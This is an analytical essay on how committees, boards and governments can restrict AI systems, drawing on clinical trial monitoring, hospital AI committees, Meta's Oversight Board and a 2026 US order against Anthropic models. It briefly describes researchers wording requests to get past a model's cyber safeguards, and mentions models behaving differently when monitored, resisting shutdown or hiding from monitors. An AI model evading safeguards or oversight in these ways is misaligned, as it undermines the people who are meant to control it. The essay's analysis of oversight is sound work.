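In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, proposed that companies adopt a policy on who may use a model internally and for what. An internal deployment team would apply the policy day to day, and an internal deployment oversight board would approve internal uses and check that the team was doing its job. Apollo wants the board to include people with a range of expertise, not only engineers.

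A board of this kind would have had a clear reason to meet on 27 June, because handling alerts about internal tests would have been part of its regular work. It could also have set standing rules for such tests. But managers could disband it, as they can any internal committee. A company could reduce that problem by having the board report to a committee that management doesn't control. OpenAI already has such a committee.

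OpenAI's September proposal could produce much the same result in a different way. If a training run can't continue without a written safety case, somebody has to formally accept or reject it well before release. It would matter a great deal whether Jain, Altman or Kolter made that decision. OpenAI was still working on the framework when it published the proposal.

### Why there are so few known vetoes

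There were two formal delays in the roughly 20 months between the committee's reform and Kolter's testimony, a number that could have two opposite explanations. Managers may fix or drop unsafe plans before any vote because they know the committee would refuse them, or management may make the decisions and the committee may simply agree.

A committee that deters unsafe releases can issue the same number of vetoes as one that approves most of them. Suppose managers at two companies each plan to release ten unsafe models. At the first company, managers drop eight of the plans because they fear the committee, and it vetoes the other two. At the second, managers don't fear the committee, so they submit all ten plans, and it vetoes two and approves eight. Both committees have issued two vetoes, but the second company has released eight unsafe models and the first has released none.

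A better test is to compare releases, which the committee normally reviews, with internal work, which it normally doesn't. If managers are careful because of the committee, they should be more careful about releases. The 2026 record looks consistent with this. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra over a fairly subtle fault, whereas in June and July it let internal tests continue after alerts that turned out to be serious.

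That pattern has other explanations. A bad release is public and can drive away customers and bring lawsuits, so managers would be careful about releases even without a committee. Public embarrassment and pressure from Congress also seem to have been enough to make OpenAI much more cautious about internal work after the July incident, with no known vote by anyone outside management.

The committee probably has some real influence over releases. Kolter described that influence under oath, and the requests for data show that models wait for the committee's review. It seems to have less influence over internal use, where every known decision, reckless or cautious, came from management or its staff. In the same lawsuit, Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the corporation is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering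 a question about research staff, so he may have been speaking loosely, but his description leaves out the committee that is supposed to provide oversight.

The first story also depends on information, because managers have little reason to fear a committee that will never find out. In October 2026 Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote to the committee and two other oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they deny that they leaked information to the press or dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs allowed. They say the firings have made former colleagues afraid to speak, and ask OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. This is one side of a dispute, and OpenAI may have had good reasons for the firings. Either way, if employees believe that raising a concern could get them fired,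 fewer of them will write to Kolter, and he will learn less about what the models are doing before release.

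## Committees with a longer record: medicine and Meta's Oversight Board

In a large clinical trial, the oversight committee, called a data monitoring committee, usually knows more about the results than the company that pays for the trial. Its members look at the results while the trial is still running and may recommend that it continue, change or stop. Most are doctors who know the disease, at least one is a statistician, and some committees add an ethicist or a patient. Members should have no role in running the trial and no financial interest in its outcome.

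Many trials are blinded, so neither patients nor their doctors know who is taking the drug and who is taking a placebo. Only the committee and the statistician who prepares its reports can see how each group is doing. If doctors heard after six months that patients on the drug were doing slightly better, some would stop enrolling patients because they might get the placebo, and nobody would find out whether the difference was real. The committee sends its recommendation to the sponsor, the company or agency responsible for the trial. The sponsor may reject it, but would then have to justify that decision to regulators and to the ethics boards that approved the trial.

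The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which the US government funded, tested three drugs on people who had survived a heart attack. Irregular heartbeats put such patients at higher risk of sudden death, and many doctors were already prescribing the drugs because they suppressed those beats. In April 1989 the trial's monitoring committee recommended stopping two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. By the final count, 63 of the 755 patients taking them had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. A doctor with a few dozen heart patients could hardly have noticed the higher death rate, because some of those patients would have died without the drugs.

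The trial went on with the third drug, moricizine, so the committee had restricted the trial rather than ended it. Researchers also stopped testing moricizine in 1991, after more patients died in their first two weeks on it than on placebo. Continuing was reasonable on the evidence available in 1989 and produced a firm answer, but it exposed patients to a drug that proved harmful.

### Why early looks need stronger evidence

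A committee that checks a trial's results repeatedly has several chances to mistake luck for a real effect. Suppose a trial has two groups of equal size, one on a drug and one on placebo, and ends after 200 deaths. The committee checks the results after every 40 deaths. If the drug does nothing, each death is equally likely to occur in either group.

A difference is conventionally called significant if chance alone would produce one that large only about 5% of the time. With a single look at the end, a split of 114 deaths to 86 would meet that standard. But if the committee applies the same standard at all five looks, a drug with no effect has about a 14% chance of seeming to help or harm at at least one of them.

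A stopping boundary sets in advance how strong the evidence must be to stop a trial each time the data are reviewed. The American statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed one of the best-known boundaries in 1979. It requires very strong evidence early in the trial and close to the usual standard at the end, which keeps the overall risk of a false result at about 5%.

| Deaths so far | Split that meets the 5% standard at one look | Split the O'Brien–Fleming boundary requires |
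|---|---|---|
| 40 | 27 to 13 | 35 to 5 |
| 80 | 49 to 31 | 55 to 25 |
| 120 | 71 to 49 | 75 to 45 |
| 160 | 93 to 67 | 95 to 65 |
| 200 | 114 to 86 | 115 to 85 |

In this example, the boundary at every look is a difference of 30 deaths between the two groups. After 40 deaths, a difference that large would occur by chance less than once in 500,000 trials. With five looks, the final split has to be 115 to 85, only slightly wider than the 114 to 86 needed with a single look.

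Many trials use a looser boundary for harm than for benefit. Doctors need strong evidence before they give a new drug to millions of people, but they can stop giving it to volunteers without knowing exactly how harmful it is. Committees also treat the boundaries as guides, and may weigh side effects or results from other trials.

An AI committee has the same problem with repeated looks. If engineers compare an assistant's error rate with its normal level every week, and raise an alarm whenever the difference meets the 5% standard, an assistant that is working normally has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. That may be tolerable if an alarm leads only to closer logging. It is a bigger problem when managers keep requesting tests in the hope of getting a restriction lifted. As with votes, the committee should therefore use the strict boundary for lifting restrictions and a looser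 one for imposing them.

### What a trial has that an AI company lacks

An AI company could easily copy some features of these committees. It can write down its boundaries before it sees any results and have somebody outside the product team do the analysis. It can't give its committee sole access to the results, because the company runs the system and already has the logs. An AI committee usually starts out knowing less than management, so it needs a right to records more than it needs secrecy.

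A trial also has a fixed question. The heart trial tested whether suppressing irregular beats would prevent deaths, so its committee knew what to count. A committee that oversees an agent has to watch for leaked data, deception, break-ins and harms nobody has listed yet. If it tracks fifty measures, a few will look alarming by chance.

The comparison group is even harder to replace. If complaints about an AI assistant double after an update, the update may be at fault, or the assistant may have twice as many users. A company can sometimes create a comparison group by leaving a random half of its customers on the old version, and a hospital can introduce a tool on some wards before others. This works for frequent, limited harms, but it would be useless for something like the Hugging Face hack, where even one event is unacceptable and there is no second group of companies to compare.

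Drugs also stay the same throughout a trial, whereas developers keep changing a model's instructions and tools. A pill has the same effect whether or not anyone is monitoring the patient, but a capable model may behave differently when it is being monitored.

### How Michigan switched off its sepsis alert

Hospital AI committees work under conditions closer to an AI company's, because they oversee software already in use and usually have no comparison group. In April 2020, the committee at the University of Michigan's hospital switched off an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

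The alert came from the Epic Sepsis Model, which many hospitals get from Epic Systems, a maker of medical-record software. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100 for the chance of developing sepsis in the next six hours, and Michigan alerts staff when the score reaches 6. After the first Covid-19 patients arrived, nurses reported more alerts than they could handle. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports that the hospital paused the alerts three to four weeks after its first Covid admission.

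In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues write that the hospital's clinical AI governing committee made the decision. They blame dataset shift, a mismatch between the data developers used to build a model and the data it receives in use. Covid patients had fevers without bacterial sepsis, which changed the relationship between the two.

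Wong and colleagues checked the nurses' impression against records from 24 hospitals in four health systems. They compared the third week before each system's first Covid case with the third week after it:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 | −35% |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 | +43% |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% | More than doubled |

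The hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, which explains part of the change. If none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, the 953 alerts would have covered 14% of the remaining patients. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from new patients who were sicker, from errors, or from both. The nurses were right about the number of alerts, but Wong and colleagues did not test whether the alerts were accurate, so the study can't confirm that dataset shift caused the increase.

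The committee did not need to settle that question first, because even accurate alerts do little good if nurses have no time to respond to them. It could have tried a milder measure, such as raising the threshold above 6, but in April 2020 nobody knew which scores were meaningful for Covid patients.

Later evidence suggests that stopping the model also did little harm. According to a summary by NHLBI, the US government's heart, lung and blood institute, a study of 38,455 stays at the same hospital in 2018 and 2019 found that the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%, while sending alerts for 18% of stays. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis, and doctors may have spotted some of those patients without the alert. A committee loses little by stopping a tool like this, so it can act on a complaint from the wards without waiting for proof.

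The published accounts differ on what to call the decision. Finlayson and colleagues write that the committee decommissioned the model, while Wong and colleagues call it a pause. Karandeep Singh, who headed the committee, also called it a pause in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. He described the alert threshold there in the present tense, so the alerts had probably resumed by then. Because Singh co-wrote both the Finlayson and Wong papers, every detailed account of the committee's role comes at least partly from its chair.

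### What hospital committees are responsible for

The Michigan committee acted on a tool already in use, but its current charter mostly covers new ones. According to Michigan Medicine's *Clinical Intelligence Committee Charter*, the committee meets for an hour and a half each month and can endorse or defer a proposed tool. An endorsement needs representatives of at least six of nine departments, and every voting member present must agree. Before deciding whether doctors should use a new model, the committee can have it run in the background for six months, with its results kept out of patient care.

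Unanimity makes sense here because a deferral only delays a tool that nobody depends on yet, and the background run gives the committee evidence at almost no risk to patients. But the committee's responsibilities, as listed in the charter, don't include monitoring a tool after launch or switching one off. If the alerts went wrong again, the committee could call an extra meeting, but only after someone told it about the problem.

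It is hard to say how common this gap is. AI Health Pulse, a newsletter by the consultant Christopher Hutchins, claims that the American Hospital Association studied the charters of health systems' AI committees and found that fewer than one in five committees were responsible for monitoring tools after deployment, responding to incidents or correcting faults. The newsletter gives no title, date, sample size or link for the study, so readers can't check the figure and it shouldn't count as evidence.

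Fierce Healthcare's *AI use is common among health systems. Fleshed-out governance is not* reports a 2025 survey of health systems' finance chiefs, in which 70% had some process for governing AI but only 18% called their AI programme mature. That 18% is also "fewer than one in five", but it measures the maturity of programmes, not whether committees have charters. *Overview* (2026), an introduction to AI governance at academic medical centres, cites another 2025 survey in which 84% of US health systems had an AI steering committee but only 10% kept an automated inventory of the tools in use. Without such an inventory, a committee may not know that there is a tool to restrict.

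Monitoring happens without a committee. About 79% of American hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024 evaluated or monitored at least some of it after introducing it, and several groups usually shared the job. The more likely weakness is that nobody in particular has to act on the findings. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026), which drew on consultations with health systems, developers and regulators, reports that clear accountability for each clinical AI tool is "often lacking in practice".

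Joyce and colleagues add that hospitals can't rely on their ordinary safety reports, partly because patients and families are often the first to notice a problem, but most don't know that an AI tool played any part in their care. The paper recommends a named owner for each tool, a simple button for staff to report odd results, and emergency plans for pausing or retiring a tool. It also recommends that one team run a tool and another oversee it, with no shared members if possible. Finlayson and colleagues would have the committee tell people who report concerns how it responded, which seems an easy way to encourage people to keep reporting.

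Unlike a committee inside an AI company, a hospital can switch to another supplier. CommonSpirit Health, which runs 150 hospitals, was renegotiating a contract for software that writes up doctors' conversations with patients. The supplier could not meet its requirements on the use of patient data, so a 25-member committee dropped the supplier, according to the American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026). The committee had leverage because the supplier needed a new agreement to continue. It would have had much less in the middle of a long contract.

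### Utah's acne pilot

In October 2026 Utah began to let an AI system prescribe acne treatments to new patients, with doctors' supervision loosening in stages. The system belongs to a company called Nolla Health and can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages:

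| Stage | What the physician does |
|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Approves every prescription before the patient gets it |
| Up to the 500th patient | Reviews every decision afterwards |
| After that | Checks a sample each week |

Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lasts 12 months from the day the service opens, unless the parties extend it. It relaxes certain rules for this one use and states that Utah does not endorse the technology. Patients physically harmed by the system can still sue under any law the agreement doesn't waive.

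Evidence of safety comes from how the first 100 patients fared, not from reaching that number. If the physicians find no serious mistakes in the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of serious mistakes could still be as high as 3%, at the 95% confidence level. After 500 without one, it could be as high as 0.6%. A mistake that happens once in 1,000 prescriptions would have about a 10% chance of appearing in the first 100 and a 39% chance of appearing in the first 500.

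The first stage can therefore reveal frequent errors but not rare, serious ones. That may be enough for acne creams, because most mistakes will cause nothing worse than a rash. Exceptions include prescribing a cream that is unsuitable during pregnancy and mistaking a different skin disease for acne. The state would learn more about these mistakes from test cases written for them than from another few hundred ordinary patients.

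Even a clean record may only mean that tired physicians approved whatever they saw. A better test would have a second physician decide on the same patients without seeing the system's choice. If the system and that physician disagreed on 8 patients in 100, and two physicians also disagreed on 8 in 100, the system's choices would fall within the normal range of medical opinion.

Dropping approval in advance is the biggest step, because from the 101st patient onwards someone can use the wrong cream before a physician looks at the case. The state should first establish that physicians could have corrected the mistakes they caught in the first stage even a few days later, without lasting harm. The first stage also needs to last long enough for skin reactions to appear. If the service signs up 50 people a day, it will reach the second stage on its third day, before most reactions have appeared.

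The move to weekly samples requires a different kind of evidence, which has to show that a sample would reveal a decline. Suppose the system writes 1,000 prescriptions a week and physicians check 100 of them. Normally 1% are wrong, and the physicians raise an alarm when they find at least four errors, which leads to about one false alarm a year. If the error rate triples to 3%, they have a 35% chance of noticing each week, so noticing takes nearly three weeks on average. By then the system will have written about 85 wrong prescriptions. That is probably acceptable for acne drugs, but it would not be for insulin.

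Utah already had a pilot in which an AI system from another company, Doctronic, renews existing prescriptions. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and then a random sample of about 10%. Counting by class is sensible, because a good record with one kind of drug is weak evidence about another. Nolla's system has fewer drugs to choose from, but its task is harder because no doctor has already decided that the patient should have the treatment.

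Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board wrote to the state on 20 April 2026 with concerns about the Doctronic pilot, which was already under way. The state replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), thanking them for their clinical expertise. The pilot agreement was with two other state bodies, so the board members could not stop the pilot themselves. An independent medical panel with a vote on each change of stage would have given them a more useful role than objecting by letter.

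### How Meta's Oversight Board works

Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions about what people may post on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced the idea in 2018, when the company faced scandals over privacy and its part in violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar. Meta put $130 million into an independent trust to pay for the Board and added $150 million in 2022.

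Meta's Oversight Board has 20 members from around the world. Users can appeal to it and Meta can refer cases, but the Board chooses which to hear. It first asks whether a decision followed Meta's own rules, then whether those rules respect international human rights law. On the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino, 2026), Kenji Yoshino, a Board member and constitutional lawyer, compares this to a court that first applies a statute and then asks whether it is constitutional.

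Meta has promised to follow the Oversight Board's decisions on whether a particular post stays up. It must respond publicly to the Board's wider recommendations but may reject them. By July 2026 the Board had issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations, according to Yoshino and Lemos. By the Board's count, Meta had fully or partly adopted about 75% of the recommendations.

A case from Cambodia involved both powers. In 2023 the Board ordered Meta to take down a video in which the prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened political opponents. Meta obeyed, although Yoshino recalls that Board members feared Hun Sen would throw Facebook out of the country. The Board also recommended suspending his accounts for six months, but it couldn't require this, and Meta refused.

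Even so, Yoshino thinks the recommendations have had more effect than the binding orders. Many of the orders corrected obvious mistakes that Meta would have reversed anyway after a careful look, while the recommendations addressed the causes of those mistakes. For example, Meta began labelling manipulated media after the Board considered a misleading video of Joe Biden.

Two other recommendations are close to the choices an AI committee faces. Under a programme called cross-check, Meta left posts by some prominent users up for days while it gave them an extra review, even after identifying them as breaking the rules. Aswad, Carozza and colleagues write in *Why Don't All Tech Companies Have Independent Oversight?* that this was when the posts spread fastest, and the Board told Meta to remove them during the review. The Board also asked for gentler penalties for minor violations. Since early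 2025, some first-time offenders have been able to complete a short lesson instead of getting a strike that could count towards limits on their account. The Board has therefore made Meta milder as well as stricter.

### Should AI companies copy it?

Yoshino and Lemos propose independent bodies that rule on specific decisions and publish their reasons, judging each company against the values it claims to hold. Such a body would have funding that the company can't take back, fixed and staggered terms, members from many regions, and a duty to act. It would also need a standard that the company couldn't rewrite for its own convenience. They cite their fellow Board member Suzanne Nossel, who objects that Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how the model should behave, has no means of enforcement and does not recognise users' rights. An outside board could enforce the constitution, at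 least in cases that somebody brings to it.

*The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* (Douek, 2024), a long study in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, is a useful test of this case because it gives the Board substantial credit. It finds that the Board is meaningfully independent, has won reforms that campaigners had sought for years, and has revealed how Meta's systems work. But it argues that the Board has repeatedly avoided the hardest questions, which it was created to answer, and hasn't explained what understanding of free speech guides its decisions, so people can't easily predict them.

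The best-known example is Donald Trump's suspension from Facebook after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. The Board agreed that Meta had been right to suspend him, but criticised it for doing so indefinitely without any standard for his return. It gave Meta six months to choose a proper penalty, and Meta settled on two years. The Board was right that a restriction needs a condition for lifting it, but it left Meta to write that condition. An AI committee that did the same would hand the most contested decision back to the managers it was supposed to check.

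The Board had some reason to be cautious, because Meta knew more about what it could enforce, and a new institution that overreached in its first months might not have lasted. But an outside body can set a deadline and a minimum standard without designing the whole penalty, and it can say what it will do if the company's answer isn't good enough.

Douek also objects that the Board measures its success by counting the recommendations Meta carries out, without checking whether they improve users' lives. The 75% figure has this weakness, and a board could also raise its score by asking for easier changes. A better measure for an AI board would be whether the kinds of incidents it had ruled on became less frequent.

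The Board's small caseload has drawn criticism too. It has made two hundred decisions in about six years, or roughly three a month, while Meta makes millions of decisions about posts every day. Kate Klonick, a law professor who studied the Board's creation from inside Meta, thinks this criticism is misguided, because most mistakes are simple errors that the company is happy to correct, and the Board's value is in the rules it changes. She reports that some of Meta's most senior people tried to stop the Board from being created but later came to like it, partly because it does hard thinking for the company's policy staff. Their approval could mean that the Board is useful, or that it seldom requires much of Meta.

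Slowness is a more serious obstacle for AI. The Board's rules allow about 90 days for an ordinary case, and the faster procedure it introduced in 2023 takes between two days and a month. A two-day ruling on the Hugging Face hack might have come just as the agents gained administrator access, and only if the Board had accepted the case on the first day.

Content cases are also easier for outsiders to judge, because the main evidence is usually a post that every member can read or watch in a few minutes. The evidence about a suspect model may be thousands of long records that only the company holds. Kevin Frazier, who hosted the podcast, doubts that any single body would have the knowledge, time and resources for the hardest AI decisions.

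A board like Meta's could still do slower work well, such as reviewing a restriction after a company has imposed it. The board could decide whether the company had good reasons for the restriction and whether it met its own conditions before lifting it. It could also hear appeals from people harmed by a restriction, such as a security researcher whose work a malware filter keeps blocking. The Oversight Board already gets many of its cases from users who think Meta went too far.

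Its authority would remain fragile. Douek points out that the Board's orders have force only while Meta agrees that they do. Yoshino replies that Meta has never broken its promise on individual posts, and the Cambodian case is good evidence that it will obey even when doing so harms its interests. But losing one video, or even one country, would hurt a company much less than withdrawing its best model while a rival catches up. To make its promise hold in that situation, an AI company would have to put it in a contract that somebody else could enforce, as OpenAI did when it agreed terms with the attorneys general.

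Companies may rarely create oversight boards voluntarily. Klonick says that other platforms, including TikTok, considered creating their own boards but decided against it because their reputations weren't suffering as badly as Meta's. Yoshino says the Oversight Board came "out of utter crisis", and expects AI companies to create something similar only after a crisis of their own.

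## Government orders, and who oversees the committee

Governments can restrict an AI system without waiting for a company to set up a committee. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone.

### The order of 12 June

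Fable and Mythos were three days old and shared one underlying model. Fable was on general sale, with strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only a few organisations could use it, to find and fix software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable's safeguards. They worded their requests so that Fable identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

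The order reached Anthropic at 5.21 on a Friday afternoon and took effect at once. It covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern, and officials had offered only verbal evidence. The company's other models stayed available.

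| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June | Commerce issues the order, and Anthropic disables both models for all users |
| 16 June | Bloomberg publishes the letter |
| 23 June | An Anthropic customer sues the government |
| 26 June | Commerce exempts trusted partners from the order for Mythos |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the order for both models |
| 1 July | Fable returns worldwide |

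The model with fewer safeguards came back first. It had few users, and Anthropic knew who they were, so the company could enforce an allowlist, whereas Fable was available to hundreds of millions of people. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, notes that the second letter also exempted foreign employees of Anthropic and its partners but left Fable under the order.

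To get Fable back, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small AI system that checks requests and blocks suspicious ones. It stops the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time and sends blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. It also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, quick reports of serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research.

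Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic on 30 June that a licence was "no longer required", according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). He said this was because the company had agreed to detect and address the models' security risks, ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models* reports. Bove (2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

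### How dangerous the bypass was

Anthropic says the bypass was minor. It tested other models and found that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, even its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If that is right, switching off Fable removed very little danger, because an attacker could have used another model. In the earlier calculation, L should count only the loss that running the system adds, which would be close to zero here.

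The government's worry was still reasonable. Anthropic says that Mythos can find and exploit flaws better than any other model and nearly all human experts, and Fable is the same model with stronger safeguards. On the first day, officials could not know whether the technique would give access to the rest of those abilities. Mayer Brown has doubts about the law but accepts that the public record gave the department some factual basis for fearing use by foreign military intelligence.

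Neither account has had much outside checking. Anthropic's evidence comes from its own tests. In its 12 June statement, Anthropic described the technique as asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws, and it mentioned the exploit code only in its later account. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out that the government published neither the order nor its reasons.

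The most useful evidence may come from the Commerce Department's own AI testers, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic says the center tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If so, the department had people who could have told Lutnick how serious the report was.

### The legal basis and the lawsuit

The order was an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a certain export. Commerce has often used such letters to control chip sales to China. This letter relied on two provisions. The first allows interim controls on new technologies essential to national security. The second allows controls where there is an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use in listed countries, such as China and Russia.

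Lawyers doubted both parts of this argument. The second provision concerns particular countries, but the order covered every foreign national. It was also unclear whether anyone had exported anything. According to Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026), the order was new mainly because the department applied laws on transferring technology to the mere use of a model. Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software in the cloud was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over such access.

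The Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the department's best reply. Rival laboratories can send a model huge numbers of questions and train their own model on the answers, so access might eventually give away the technology. But programmers can also reconstruct something like the source code from finished software, yet the export rules do not treat showing finished software to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The essay calls the department's reading "a considerable stretch".

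Legion LegalTech, a legal software company with employees in Canada, asked a federal judge to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). The company said in its complaint that Fable was integral to building and running its product, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), one of the firm's lawyers says the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". Legion dropped the case once access returned, so no court decided the question, and the department could use the same legal theory again.

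### What a standing body could have done differently

A body with an established procedure would probably have asked Anthropic, before signing an order, whether it could separate its users by nationality. A phone call would have been enough to learn that it could not, so a limit meant for some users would apply to all of them. The officials could then have chosen between a shutdown and a restriction that Anthropic could enforce.

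Such a restriction was available, because Anthropic already had classifiers that recognised cybersecurity requests. For a week or two, it could have sent all such requests to an older model while Fable kept answering everything else. Security researchers would have lost the new model's help, but novelists and accountants would have noticed no change. Mythos could have stayed open to the partners the government later approved.

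The department's testers could have tried the technique during the same period and compared the results with other models. Anthropic is now drafting a scale for this purpose with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale scores a bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. Anthropic hopes the scale will let developers and governments discuss severity in the same terms. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two measures, but a developer should not be the only one scoring bypasses of its own model.

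The need for speed is the best argument for what the department did. If the bypass had opened up all of Mythos's abilities, attackers could have broken into hospital or bank systems during a week of consultation. An emergency body therefore needs to be able to act first and investigate afterwards. It can limit the damage from a mistake by having its first order expire quickly, for example after three days.

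It is harder to decide what should happen on the fourth day. For a company committee, a review date seemed better than an expiry date, because a dangerous system should not regain its powers just because the committee is slow. But officials who have issued a secret order have less reason to review it quickly, and the people it harms cannot contest reasons they haven't seen. A government's emergency order should therefore narrow by default. This one could have narrowed to cybersecurity requests after three days, unless the testers had confirmed a wider danger.

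The government treated OpenAI more gently that month. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. A limit at that stage disrupts much less because few customers depend on the model yet. The sudden withdrawal of Fable may have had lasting effects. A manager at the software security firm Black Duck told ITPro that security leaders around the world had become wary of relying on AI services that can disappear.

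### Graded powers in the European Union

The EU's AI Act gives different people separate powers over a system that looks unsafe, and most of them include something milder than shutdown.

| Article | Who acts | When | What they can or must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | The person overseeing a high-risk system | When they judge it necessary | Intervene, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or similar |
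| 26 | The organisation using a high-risk system | When it has reason to think that normal use endangers health, safety or basic rights | Suspend use, and tell the provider and the authorities |
| 79 | A national authority | When it finds that a risky system breaks the Act | Order correction, withdrawal or recall; restrict or ban the system if the company fails to act |
| 93 | The European Commission | When it considers a measure necessary, for example after an evaluation raises serious concern | Ask the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model |

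The powers in Articles 14 and 26 apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to Nannini and colleagues, an agent that screens job applications is high-risk, an ordinary coding agent is not, and a customer-service agent usually is not. The email assistant from the earlier examples would probably fall outside both articles, so its owner would have no duty under them to suspend it.

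An agent built on another company's model is also regulated as two things, the model and the finished system. Each has its own rules, and different companies may be responsible for them. In an emergency, a national authority might order a recruitment firm to stop using its agent when the fault is in a model that thousands of other firms also use. Only the Commission has power over the model itself.

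Many of these duties, including those in Articles 14 and 26, do not apply yet. An amendment to the Act came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules, as Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* (2026) explains. These rules now start on 2 December 2027 for standalone systems, such as those used in recruitment, and in August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. National authorities can act under Article 79 now, but companies have fewer duties to break until the high-risk rules start.

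The Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. Article 93 uses the word "request", but a provider that refuses can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before making the request, the Commission may open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer legally binding and close the case.

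Anthropic and the Commerce Department reached a similar result at the end of June, with new safeguards and a list of promises, but their talks began after the models were off. The European procedure allows talks first and a restriction if they fail. That order seems better for a bypass like the one Amazon found. It could be much too slow for an agent that is already breaking into other companies. In that case an authority should restrict the agent first, as Commerce did with the models.

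### American proposals

Two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face hack, members of both parties introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives. Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) says the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to use it.

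Despite its name, the bill offers graduated measures. According to MINT Research, the department could reduce a system's computing power or the number of people with access, remove some of its abilities, suspend it, shut it down, or make the company restore an earlier version. Restoring an earlier version would have suited Fable's users well. The bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from the technology and operate a system that took more than $100 million in computing power to train.

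Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a different kind of body on 14 July. He wants an independent organisation, led by the United States and funded by the industry, to test the most capable models for dangerous abilities in cyberattacks, biology and deception before they are released. He would base it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Testing might be voluntary at first and later become a condition of release in the United States. Faegre Drinker reports that Hassabis cites the June order as proof that companies need predictable procedures and expert review.

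| | Who decides | Trigger | Anything milder than shutdown? | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June order | The Commerce Secretary | A report that users could get past the safeguards | Yes on paper, but Anthropic could not enforce it | A customer's lawsuit, which ended without a ruling |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and the director of national intelligence | Resistance to shutdown, concealment from monitors, loss of control, or unintended behaviour that causes 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | Yes, several steps | A petition within 48 hours, which does not pause the order, and an audit |
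| Hassabis's body | Independent experts | A new model nearing release | Its main work is testing before release | A federal agency, if it follows FINRA |

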